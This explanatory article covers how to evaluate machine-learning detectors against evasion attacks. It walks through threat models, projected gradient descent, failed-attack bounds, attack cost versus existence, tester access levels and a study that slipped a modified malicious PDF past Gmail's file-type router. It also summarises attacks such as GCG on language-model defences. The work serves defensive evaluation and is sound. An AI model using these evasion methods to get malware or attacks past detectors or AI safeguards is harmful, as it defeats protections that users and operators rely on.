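# Designing adversarial robustness evaluations under constrained threat models

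## What an adversarial robustness evaluation measures

An adversarial robustness evaluation tests a machine-learning system against an opponent who chooses the inputs. Ordinary testing counts errors on inputs drawn at random from the kind of data the system will receive. This is a better guide to everyday performance than to security, since an attacker has no reason to send typical inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker needs only one such input and can search for it.

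The attack at issue is evasion, in which an attacker changes an input so that a detector or classifier gives the wrong answer they want. Evasion happens once the system is trained and in use. Attacks that corrupt the training data are called poisoning and raise different problems. Spam filters were among the early targets of evasion. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates demonstrations against them to 2004 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

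Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, work dating from 2013). Each object embedded in a PDF carries keywords that state its type, and these detectors classified a file by how often each keyword occurred in it. An attacker whose file is caught can edit it and try again until it passes, but the file format limits the edits. Removing an embedded object tends to corrupt the file, whereas adding one is easy because a PDF can carry a new version of itself on top of the old one. The attacker can therefore only increase the keyword counts.

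Some notation makes the question exact. Let x be the original file and f the classifier, so that f(x) is either "malicious" or "benign". Let S(x) be the feasible set: all the inputs the specified attacker could submit, starting from x. For the PDF attacker, S(x) contains the files that still carry the working exploit and whose keyword counts are nowhere lower than those of x. The detector is vulnerable at x if

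there is an x′ in S(x) with f(x′) = benign.

Such an x′ is a reachable evasion, even if no search has found it. Requiring x′ to lie in S(x) rules out cases such as a file with the exploit stripped out, which the detector should pass. Whether a reachable evasion exists depends on both the attacker and the detector. If S(x) is enlarged, a detector that was safe may become vulnerable without any change to its code.

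### The threat model

An evaluator must decide who the attacker is before defining S(x). A threat model records that decision by specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio and colleagues described their PDF attacker under these headings, and *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, still uses them.

The attacker's goal determines which errors the evaluation counts. In both studies, the attacker wants malware to pass as harmless while keeping its malicious behaviour. Carlini and colleagues point out that the defender may not care about the opposite error, a harmless program flagged as malware. The attacker's capability is the set of actions it is allowed to take. The PDF attacker can only add keywords, up to a maximum number. The attacker in *REPLICANT* can only insert code fragments taken from harmless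 apps, which leaves the malware's own code in place.

Knowledge is what the attacker can see of the system. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model and its defences, including the parameters and gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs.

The vulnerability condition depends on the attacker's goal and capability, which determine whether a reachable evasion exists. It does not include the attacker's knowledge, which affects how hard an evasion is to find. Researchers disagree about whether an evaluation should measure the existence of an evasion or the difficulty of finding one. McFadden and colleagues use white-box attacks to isolate the robustness that a defence adds, because black-box limits would confound that robustness with the difficulty of the search.

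Carlini and colleagues observe that robustness claims made without a threat model are often either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could alter the model's weights.

### Searching with gradients

S(x) is far too large in practice for a tester to run the detector on every member. The PDF detectors used about 100 keywords, and the experiments allowed up to 50 additions, which gives roughly 10⁴⁰ combinations for a single file. The tester therefore needs a way to tell which edits are promising.

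Most classifiers compute a score before they output a label. The detector labels an input x "malicious" when its score g(x) is zero or more and "benign" when it is below zero. An edit that lowers the score from 4 to 3 doesn't change the label, but it moves the input closer to being labeled benign. The gradient of the score, written ∇g(x), gives, for each feature, how fast the score rises when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so a step in the opposite direction lowers the score fastest over a short distance.

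Projected gradient descent, or PGD, turns this into a search. Start at the original input. Take a step against the gradient. If the step lands outside S(x), move to the nearest point inside S(x), which is the projection. Then compute the gradient again at the new point and repeat. As a formula:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α ∇g(xₜ) )

Here xₜ is the input after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection onto S(x).

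A toy detector has two features, the number of JavaScript keywords and the number of page-layout keywords, and its score is g = (JavaScript) − 2 × (page layout) + 4. A malicious file has counts (2, 1), so g = 2 − 2 + 4 = 4. The attacker can only add keywords, up to three in total. The gradient is (1, −2) everywhere. With α = 1, the first step moves the file's counts from (2, 1) to (1, 3).

That point has a score of −1 and would pass as benign, but the attacker cannot build it because it requires deleting a JavaScript keyword. The nearest permitted point is (2, 3). Its score is 0, so the detector still flags the file. The next step leads to (1, 5), which breaks both rules, and the projection brings it back to (2, 4). The score there is 2 − 8 + 4 = −2, so the file passes with three added page-layout keywords and its JavaScript intact.

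The toy detector is linear, so its slopes are the same at every point. Biggio and colleagues found that an attack on a linear detector keeps raising the count of one heavily weighted keyword until it reaches its limit, then moves on to the next. Their linear detector, a support vector machine set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions.

The usual version of PGD for images comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). It differs in that each step goes up the gradient of the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) instead of down the gradient of a malware score, and uses only the sign of each slope, so every pixel moves by the same amount before projection. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025)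 still describe PGD as a de facto standard for robustness tests in computer vision.

### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

An attacker who wants to fool a model and also to change the input as little as possible has two objectives that pull against each other. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark for attack software, sort attacks by how they handle the conflict. A fixed-budget attack sets a limit ε on the size of the change and looks for the input within that limit on which the model goes most badly wrong. A minimum-change attack, which the literature usually calls minimum-norm, looks for the smallest change that produces the error at all. With d(x, x′) for the size of the change, the two problems for a malware detector are:

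- Fixed budget: minimise g(x′) over the x′ in S(x) with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.
- Minimum change: minimise d(x, x′) over the x′ in S(x) with f(x′) = benign.

In the toy example, the budget was three additions. With a budget of two, the lowest score the attacker can reach is 0, and the file stays flagged. A minimum-change attack on the same file would return three, the smallest number of additions that removes the flag.

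For a fixed budget, testers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack found a valid evasion. For minimum change, they tend to report the median size of the change. If they have the smallest successful change for every test file, they can also work out the success rate at any budget ε by counting how many of those changes are at or below ε. A plot of the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly against ε starts at the ordinary accuracy, where ε is zero, and falls as ε grows.

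How robust a defence appears can depend on the attack budget, here the number of features an attacker may change. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) attacked PAD-SMA, an Android defence that combines training on attacked samples with a second model that flags suspicious inputs. Their attack succeeded on 36.34% of samples with fewer than 10 changed features, on 89.79% with a budget of 50, and on 94.56% with no limit. The first figure alone would make PAD-SMA look like a fairly strong defence.

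Whether an attack should be limited to small changes depends on the domain. In image classification, the budget is a proxy for whether a person would still see the same picture. For malware, Carlini and colleagues note that the modified program must keep its malicious behaviour, but that the size of the change may not matter. A budget then makes sense only as a measure of the attacker's effort, and if additions take almost no effort, the part of the curve that matters is the large-budget end.

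### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack is more conclusive evidence than a failed one. If a search finds an x′ in S(x) that the detector labels benign, the detector is not robust at x, however crude the search was, and anyone can confirm this by running the detector on x′. If the search finds no such x′, the detector may be robust at x, or the search may have missed an evasion.

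In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) formally define the true adversarial risk as the average, over the data, of the worst loss that any permitted input can cause. An evaluation measures the average loss on the inputs that one particular attack finds. Because those inputs are all permitted ones, the measured risk can equal the true risk but never exceed it. They call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

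The same holds for robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the attack. Its true value is the share that would survive the best possible attack, and so:

true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy ≤ accuracy without an attack.

Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 malicious files, and an attack then gets 30 of the 95 past it. The measured robust accuracy is 65%, but the true figure for those 100 files could be 65%, 20% or zero. A larger test set does not fix this error, because it comes from the search missing evasions, which can only make the measured figure too high. The measured figure is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if every evasion the tester counts lies in S(x). If some of the 30 files no longer run, it can fall below the true figure.

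In an early example from the PDF experiments, neural networks at first looked much more robust than support vector machines. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient is close to zero and the descent stops after a few steps. Later work calls this gradient masking. When they added a term to the attack's objective that pulled the search towards known harmless files, the attack evaded the same networks much more often.

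Large gaps of this kind turned up repeatedly in the following years. Uesato and colleagues re-tested published image defences in 2018 with stronger searches. One defence went from 75% accuracy under its original style of evaluation to 0%, and another from 75% to under 10%. PAD-SMA is a recent case from malware. Earlier tests with 15 gradient-based attacks, with no limit on the changes, had left its accuracy above 83.45%, which means that those attacks succeeded less than 16.55% of the time, against the 94.56% that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi reached. Their new attack explains only part of the difference. A version of ordinary PGD got to 79.90% in their hands, after 10,000 steps per sample and with settings tuned to the defence, which suggests that much of the earlier score reflected weak searching. (They changed feature vectors and did not rebuild the apps, so these rates describe the model's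 numerical inputs.)

An attack sometimes performs poorly because of how the software implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared implementations of the same attacks, scoring each by how close it came to the best result from all the tested attacks combined. APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another on the same image dataset. A tester who used the second library would have reported higher robustness than one who used the first.

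A failed attack can still be evidence of robustness if the search was extensive and varied, though the measured accuracy remains an upper bound. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based searches would do little better, while granting that isolated worse cases could still exist. Uesato and colleagues included this training method among the defences they attacked, and the stronger searches showed only that its accuracy was below 47%, about the same bound as before.

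Even a search that provably cannot succeed does not rule out an evasion in S(x). Doldo and colleagues noticed that PGD with a fixed step size often falls into a loop on the boundary of the permitted region, cycling through the same few points. Once PGD returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same steps forever, so the tester can stop immediately without changing the result. The loop proves only that continuing this run from its one starting point will not find an evasion, and one may still exist elsewhere in S(x).

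## Whether to test that an evasion exists or what it costs to find

A tester who fails to find an evasion can search harder, or can stop and report how much effort they spent trying to evade the detector. Researchers who test defences have mostly argued for searching harder, since an evasion may still exist. Many security operators care more about that effort, because real attackers also have limited budgets and may turn to an easier target.

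### Two quantities

For an original input x, let V(x) be 1 if a reachable evasion exists and 0 otherwise. Let C(x) be the effort a given attacker uses to find the first one, measured in queries, computing time, working hours or money. If the attacker never finds one, C(x) is infinite. Unlike V, C depends on the attacker's knowledge, method and luck, so two runs of the same randomised attack can give different values.

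Suppose a malicious file has a trillion permitted variants, of which 1,000 pass the detector. Then V = 1. An attacker who tries variants at random needs about a billion attempts on average and has only a 0.1% chance of success in a million attempts. An attacker who follows the gradient might find one that passes in 20 attempts. C would then differ by a factor of 50 million between the two attackers, even though V is the same.

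Now let A(x, b) be 1 if the attacker's search succeeds at a cost of b or less, and 0 if it does not. Every success produces an actual member of S(x) that the detector passes, and so:

A(x, b) ≤ V(x) for every finite budget b.

This is the bound on robust accuracy again, written for a single input with an explicit budget. A failed search shows only that C(x) is greater than b for this attacker. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives the matching statement for the largest change an attacker can cause in a model's output. Attacks give a lower bound on that change, and mathematical certificates give an upper bound. The exact value is NP-hard to compute in most practical cases, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

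Measured effort also errs in one direction, because it is an upper bound on the effort the best attacker would need. If a tester breaks a detector after ten hours, ten hours are enough for somebody with that tester's skill and tools, but a better attacker may need only one. A weak attack therefore makes the defence look stronger than it is on both measures, since it misses evasions that exist and overstates the effort needed to find the others.

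### The case for testing existence

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued that if two defences are equally robust, but one takes an attacker one second per input and the other takes ten, the extra nine seconds add no robustness. They considered artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, such as a cap below several thousand attack steps, meaningless. Their reasoning rests on the fact that one working bypass refutes a defence.

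Athalye and colleagues also had evidence that designers misjudge how much computation an attack needs. For two of the defences they studied, a better method removed the computational barrier that had seemed to protect the model. One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers had tried a few fixed random patterns, which left the model with 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed an attack over a larger range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the accuracy to zero. PixelDefend's designers had ruled out a direct attack on the whole system partly because of the computation it would need. They reported 46% accuracy, and the direct attack reduced it to 9%.

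*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) takes the same position in its tests of twelve language-model defences. It assumes an attacker with large computing resources, and its stated aim is to learn whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. With fewer resources, the result would partly measure the tester's limits. For example, GCG, a standard automated attack on language models, runs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise only 20 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). A tester who could run only a tenth of those queries might report a weak defence as sound.

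Cryptography is a difficulty for anyone who wants to ignore how hard an attack is to find. A forger who guesses the secret key can sign any message, so V = 1 for every signature scheme with a key of finite length. These schemes protect people because guessing the key would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues accept this kind of protection, but not for a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, 100 processors for a day cost $4,800, which many criminals could afford.

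Testing whether an evasion exists therefore also involves a cost threshold, though a very high one. It differs from an ordinary cost measurement mainly in which attackers it covers. A formal definition of cryptographic security covers every attacker who stays within a stated amount of computation, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet, whereas an experiment on a malware detector covers only the attacks the tester tried. If five attacks each fail after $10,000 of computing, those failures don't show whether a sixth would succeed.

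### The case for measuring cost

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, start from the premise that an attacker with enough resources will always defeat a system. A defence therefore works by making attacks take more work or raising the attacker's risk of getting caught, and a company has to weigh those benefits against what the defence costs. If the premise is right, V equals 1 for practically every product on the market, so measuring V cannot help anyone choose between them.

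Four of the six authors worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and the security firm Robust Intelligence, and the paper draws on their experience of working systems. It describes how Facebook filters spam in four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second checks whether the account or access token is legitimate, and the third checks whether the account behaves like a normal user's. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, using the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack. A spammer has to get past all four, usually without learning which one caught the last attempt. An evasion that takes 1,000 queries to find against the content classifier alone may be impossible to find on the live system, because the first layer blocks rapid repeated queries.

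Apruzzese and colleagues studied what attackers do in practice by going through the logs of a commercial detector that recognises phishing pages from their appearance. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages, which went to human analysts. The researchers looked at about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name in 25 of the 100, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped the image in 20. These are old tricks against text recognition, and the researchers thought it unlikely that the phishers had used gradient computations.

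That evidence supports a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. The sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so it excludes any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. A screenshot also doesn't show how the attacker came up with the page. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't use gradients. The logs do show that crude edits sometimes confuse a commercial detector, and when they do, a phisher has little reason to try anything more elaborate. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could also keep the structure of a gradient attack but pick the changes at random.

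Measuring cost raises the problem of what to count. The organisers of a 2021 competition gave contestants ten phishing pages to alter so that each page looked the same as before and got past seven detectors. Four teams managed it for all ten. The winners used 320 queries, the third-placed contestant 608 and the fourth team 9,982, which makes the winning attack look like the cheapest. But the winners were two specialists who made their last submission on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team probably automated its queries and spent little human effort on them. (The 42 days exaggerate the winners' labour, since they deliberately waited to see how their rivals did.)

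Research papers seldom count this labour. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human work. Some tests of language model safeguards do report how many hours experts worked before first breaking them. Hours are a more useful measure than queries when skill is the scarce resource, provided the tester also states how skilled the experts were and what tools they had.

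How much a query count matters depends on how many queries a system allows. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion requires. The figure rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required. About 36% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100 and another 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the eleven published black-box attacks in the comparison needed.

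Cutting an attack from 800 queries to 400 therefore changes little for most of these systems, because both counts exceed a limit of 100 and both are feasible where there is no limit. An attack that needs 90 queries would also be feasible against the systems with the 100-query limit. The survey measures access as respondents described it, so the 34.6% are systems that an outsider could try to evade, though some attempts may fail.

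### When robustness is worth paying for

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, take the economic argument further and advise most companies against building robust models. Robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and it usually makes a model less accurate on normal inputs. They set out the trade-off in a simple model. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. Let cₙ be the cost of an ordinary error and cₐ the cost of a successful attack. Leaving training costs aside, the robust classifier pays off when

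cₐ p (A − z) > cₙ (1 − p) z.

The left side is the loss from attacks that the robust classifier prevents, and the right side is the loss from its extra mistakes on normal inputs. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds and that the robust one errs on attacked inputs no more often than on normal ones. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, 1% of inputs from attackers and equal costs for both kinds of error, robustness justifies giving up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 8.7 points. The result depends on p and cₐ, which most companies can only estimate roughly. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that cₐ may be orders of magnitude larger than cₙ.

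They recommend cheaper controls first. A company can require a credit card for access, add hand-written rules, or retrain its model regularly so that an attacker's work goes out of date. They think a robust model is needed when a security breach has already exposed the model or its data, or when the company ships the model to customers and an attacker can take it apart. Antivirus software is shipped this way. Researchers reverse-engineered a detector made by the company Cylance and found strings that could be added to malicious files to make the detector classify them as harmless.

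Some evaluations measure neither whether an evasion exists nor how hard it would be for a realistic attacker to find. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) compared about 2,200 configurations of neural networks for detecting network intrusions. At a large attack budget, a network with one hidden layer and 30 features kept the success rate of gradient attacks below 30%, while deeper networks trained on attacked samples let through more than half. The researchers attribute part of this advantage to gradient masking. They also argue that real intruders have no access to gradients and would instead make blind changes to their traffic. If both claims are right, the masking leaves the evasions in place and makes them harder to find only for attackers who use gradients, whom the researchers do not expect in practice.

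### Paying once or paying for every target

The cost of finding an evasion deters an attacker only if it is large compared with the expected gain, and both depend on how often the attacker can reuse the work. Suppose an attacker spends $50,000 developing a message that gets past a spam filter and then sends it to 100,000 people. The development cost is $0.50 per message. If the filter's operator notices and blocks the message after 1,000 deliveries, the cost is $50 per message. If every recipient needs a new $50,000 search, reaching all 100,000 costs $5 billion. A test that stops at the first evasion would measure a cost of $50,000 in all three cases.

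In general, with F for the one-time cost, m for the additional cost of each target and n for the number of targets:

cost per target = F / n + m.

The first term shrinks as the attack spreads, leaving only m. A tester can estimate m by continuing after the first success and recording the cost of the second and the hundredth. Operators have some control over n, since fast detection and frequent retraining both shorten the time an attack keeps working.

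This calculation complicates an argument that Apruzzese and colleagues quote from Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos. Berlin said that the expense in cybercrime lies in engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with no common mark for defenders to detect, not in optimising an adversarial input. That may well be true, but the tool has to be built only once, after which each new attack is cheap.

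The ten-second example from Athalye and colleagues concerns m, and the amount is trivial. For 100,000 inputs on one machine, the search takes about 28 hours at one second each and under 12 days at ten seconds. A spammer could accept either, but ten minutes of skilled human work per input would add up to more than 16,000 hours. Requiring that much work per target protects against mass attacks even though V = 1 for every input, but it does not protect a single target that is worth several days of somebody's time.

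### How long a cost lasts

An estimate of what an evasion costs to find assumes certain tools, so it can become outdated as tools improve. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a large and sudden drop in the cost of finding an attack. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate in a US standards competition and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. The researcher who gave the model occasional guidance was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

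HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry that could be found efficiently. The model found one, which reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the small version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. According to the commentary *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack extends well-known tools without inventing fundamentally new mathematics, and such problems are especially well suited to AI.

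The old figure of 2⁶⁴ was the work required by the best known attack. Like any such measurement, it was an upper bound on the work the best attacker would need, and in two years reviewers had not discovered how loose the bound was. The effort needed to find an attack also fell, but it is hard to say by how much, because the two years are elapsed time and there is no count of the hours reviewers spent. The $100,000 figure is the price of a success that Anthropic chose to publish, and it doesn't account for projects that found nothing.

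HAWK is also a signature scheme, not a classifier, but evasion should be easier to automate in one respect, because a candidate evasion needs much less checking. Anthropic reports a second attack, on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES, that took the model about a week to find and two researchers nearly a month to confirm. To check an evasion, the attacker runs the detector on it. If a program can also confirm that the malware still works, the search can continue without a human.

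The HAWK result also supports the distinction that Nasr and colleagues draw between cryptographic hardness and a day of computing. The new attack still takes exponential time, so its running time multiplies with each fixed increase in key length, and larger HAWK keys remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the original strength but sacrifice much of the efficiency that made the scheme attractive. Cryptographers can restore security this way because they know how an attack's running time grows with key length. A malware detector has no equivalent setting to increase, so when a better search cuts the price of evading it from $10,000 to $100, its maker has to find a new defence and cannot know in advance how long that will take.

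An estimate of the effort needed to find an evasion needs a date and a description of the attacker's tools, because it holds only until someone finds a better method. A valid evasion, however, remains valid as long as the detector and the permitted actions stay the same.

### Cheaper routes to the same goal

Attackers want money or access, and evading a classifier may be an expensive way to get it. If evasion costs C and another route costs R, the attacker's cost is the lower of the two. Suppose a company raises the cost of evading its classifier from $100 to $10,000, but a stolen account that avoids the classifier sells for $200. The attacker's cost rises only from $100 to $200, because the attacker can buy the account instead.

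Raff and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why they consider most white-box attacks impractical. Malware authors can buy packing tools, which disguise a program's contents, so they don't need to optimise against a model. Someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis can change the patient's record more easily than the pixels of a scan. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also found that attackers have methods other than generating adversarial examples.

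A packed program and a phishing page with a blurred logo are both changed inputs that a detector misclassifies. If the threat model lets the attacker make such changes, they are reachable evasions and show with very little effort that V = 1. They are also a reason to test a wider set of changes, since a model that withstands tiny pixel changes may still fail on a cropped image. But the altered medical record never passes through the classifier, so only a review of the whole system can reveal it, not an evasion test.

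Testing only the model can also miss an evasion that works through the surrounding system. Apruzzese and colleagues mention an attack on image recognition that exploited the software that prepares pictures for the model. The software turned the attacker's picture into a different one, which the model labelled correctly. To catch this, f has to stand for the complete path from submission to decision. Under the same definition, a layered defence like Facebook's also gets credit when other layers would stop an evasion that gets past the content classifier.

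### Which decisions need V and which need C

A claim that a defence makes a model robust is a claim about V. One valid evasion for an input that the defence was supposed to protect disproves the claim for that input, whether the evasion cost a dollar or a million dollars to find. The test should therefore not limit the attacker's budget unless the claim specifies a limit.

Operators need to know whether an evasion exists (V) when attackers can work offline on their own copy of the detector, as they can with antivirus software, because query limits and account checks then have no effect. They also need to know V when a single success would do more damage than they can accept, or when the system will stay in use for years without updates. In these situations, the difficulty of finding an evasion today gives little assurance. A search can only show that an evasion exists (V = 1), so an operator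 who needs assurance that none exists (V = 0) needs a proof.

C is the quantity to use for decisions about money and priorities. A company choosing between two spam filters that both have known evasions learns nothing from V, but it can compare what the next thousand evasions of each filter would cost. It can also use C to help decide how many queries to allow a customer, how often to retrain, and whether to spend the next $100,000 on a more robust model or on account checks. For each of these decisions, the company also needs to know what attackers stand to gain and whether they have a cheaper way to get it.

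One long search can show both whether evasions exist and what they cost to find, if the tester records the cost of each success and plots the success rate against budget. Suppose a search evades a detector on 5% of malicious files for $1,000 or less per file, and on 60% for $10,000 or less. Thieves who earn $500 per file and search no more efficiently than the tester would lose money on at least 95% of the files, so the operator might reasonably keep the detector in service for now. But a claim in a paper that the detector is robust would be false for at least 60% of the files.

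## How much access to give the tester

Robustness tests commonly assume the access needed for white-box evasion, but few of the practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed gave outsiders that access. Testers assume it for two reasons, and each supports a different conclusion.

There are two reasons to give the tester white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters. The first is that a real attacker may also have them, because a company may publish its model, ship it to customers or lose it in a breach. A white-box test then imitates that attacker, and the effort it takes is an estimate of the attacker's effort. The second is that gradients help the tester find out whether a reachable evasion exists, including one that an attacker with less access might find by luck or by working on a similar model. This reason holds even if no real attacker has gradients, because once the tester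 has found a file that the detector passes, anyone who submits that file will get past the detector, however they got it.

Real attackers' lack of white-box access is a reason to doubt a white-box test's estimate of how much effort an attack takes, but not its finding that an evasion exists. Schwinn and colleagues call white-box tests the most accurate measure of a defence because full access permits the strongest attacks. McFadden and colleagues add that a defender hardening their own model already has complete access to it.

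### Kerckhoffs's principle

Attackers may know a lot about a system even when they cannot see its parameters. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography dating from 1883, a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about its design except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and tell evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, even in a black-box threat model.

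The principle allows a small secret under two conditions. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and attackers must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness drawn for every input can qualify, as long as the evaluation assumes that attackers know its distribution. A fixed random vector added to the model's output does not, because an attacker who can predict the normal output can subtract it from the observed one and recover the vector. According to Athalye and colleagues, any convincing threat model must at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can query the model.

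Some researchers have instead tested defences against an attacker who doesn't know that a defence exists, by building evasions for the undefended model and feeding them to the defended one. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) re-examined two image defences. One put a neural network in front of the classifier to remove adversarial noise. Its designers had described their attacks as white-box, while conceding that the attacker was unaware of the noise remover. Athalye and Carlini ran ordinary PGD through the noise remover and the classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%. No pixel changed by more than 4 of its 255 brightness levels, a tighter limit than the designers had considered. Accuracy also fell to 0% for the other defence, which swapped random pixels for their neighbours and then smoothed the image.

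The original test searched for evasions of the wrong f. Its attacks used the gradients of the classifier alone, but the defended system also included the noise remover. An attacker unaware of the defence can still refute it by succeeding, and Carlini and Wagner originally used such attackers to show that some defences failed even against them. However, a failed attack of this kind is very little evidence that the defence is robust. Athalye and Carlini expect any serious attacker to consider that a defence may be present, and they note that even under a black-box threat model, the attacker lacks only the defence's exact parameters.

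### What each level of access shows

Researchers use "black-box" for different kinds of access. In one of the 2026 malware studies below, the black-box attacker sees the detector's numerical score for every query, and in another only the label. The toy PDF detector from the first section, which scores a file as g = (JavaScript) − 2 × (page layout) + 4, shows how much this difference matters. An attacker who may add up to three keywords has nine possible edits, and only adding three page-layout keywords gets the file past the detector.

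A tester with the parameters can read off the slopes, 1 and −2, and pick the right edit without submitting anything. They can also try to prove that no evasion exists. A tester without the parameters could establish this only by trying every permitted input.

A tester who sees scores can recover the same slopes with two queries. One extra JavaScript keyword raises the score from 4 to 5, and one extra page-layout keyword lowers it to 2. For a detector with 100 features, the tester needs about 100 such queries and must repeat them wherever the slopes change. The method also depends on informative scores. Carlini and colleagues warn that thresholding a model's outputs can defeat score-based attacks without making the model more robust, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) makes the same point. A score-based attack may therefore fail only because the model rounds its scores.

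A tester who sees only labels gets "malicious" for both of those test files and cannot tell which was the better move. Label-only attacks need many more queries, although a defence is less likely to mislead them by accident. Carlini and colleagues say it is not unusual for a black-box attack on images to take over 100,000 queries. If a label-only attack fails after 1,000 queries, the failure is therefore evidence mainly about how many queries the attack needs.

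An attacker can also use a transfer attack, which means training a substitute model and submitting only the finished file, without querying the target. Suppose the substitute has slopes of 2 and −1. Both values are wrong but have the right sign, so an attacker who uses the full budget will add three page-layout keywords and pass the real detector. An attacker who stops at the first file that fools the substitute may stop too early. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise testers to use inputs that the substitute gets wrong with high confidence, and to attack several substitutes at once. When a transfer attack fails, the target may be robust or the substitute may be a poor match for it.

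### The Gmail file-type router

Attackers sometimes have white-box access to a deployed system. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to help identify the type of each attachment, and Google had released the same network as open-source software, so anyone could have downloaded its parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, an October 2025 study led by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, sent sample files through Gmail and found that Gmail's version behaved like the public one.

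Magika routes files and doesn't look for malware. Gmail first checks an attachment against signatures of known threats. Magika then helps choose a scanner that specialises in that type of file, such as PDFs or Windows programs. If a malicious PDF goes to the scanner for Windows programs, it may get through without the attacker having to fool the PDF scanner. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, in three blocks of 512 from the beginning, middle and end.

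The researchers took 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 types, and adapted GCG, an attack on language models, to change bytes in place. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to find promising positions, tries new values there and keeps the best. When the files did not have to keep working, changing 5 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of them. The researchers then tested seven common types, including PDF, ZIP and Word files, and changed only bytes that the file format leaves free. With that limit, the attack reached 90% with 13 bytes and eventually succeeded on every file. They checked that malicious behaviour survived only for the files in a separate demonstration, and relied on the format's rules to infer that the others were still valid.

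In that demonstration, Gmail delivered a modified malicious PDF to an account the researchers controlled. The attack required more than fooling Magika. The researchers had picked a PDF that popular antivirus products missed, and they also had to get past an older kind of file-type check and remove the file's extension, because Gmail appeared to send anything ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner. Some recipients' computers might not open a file without an extension.

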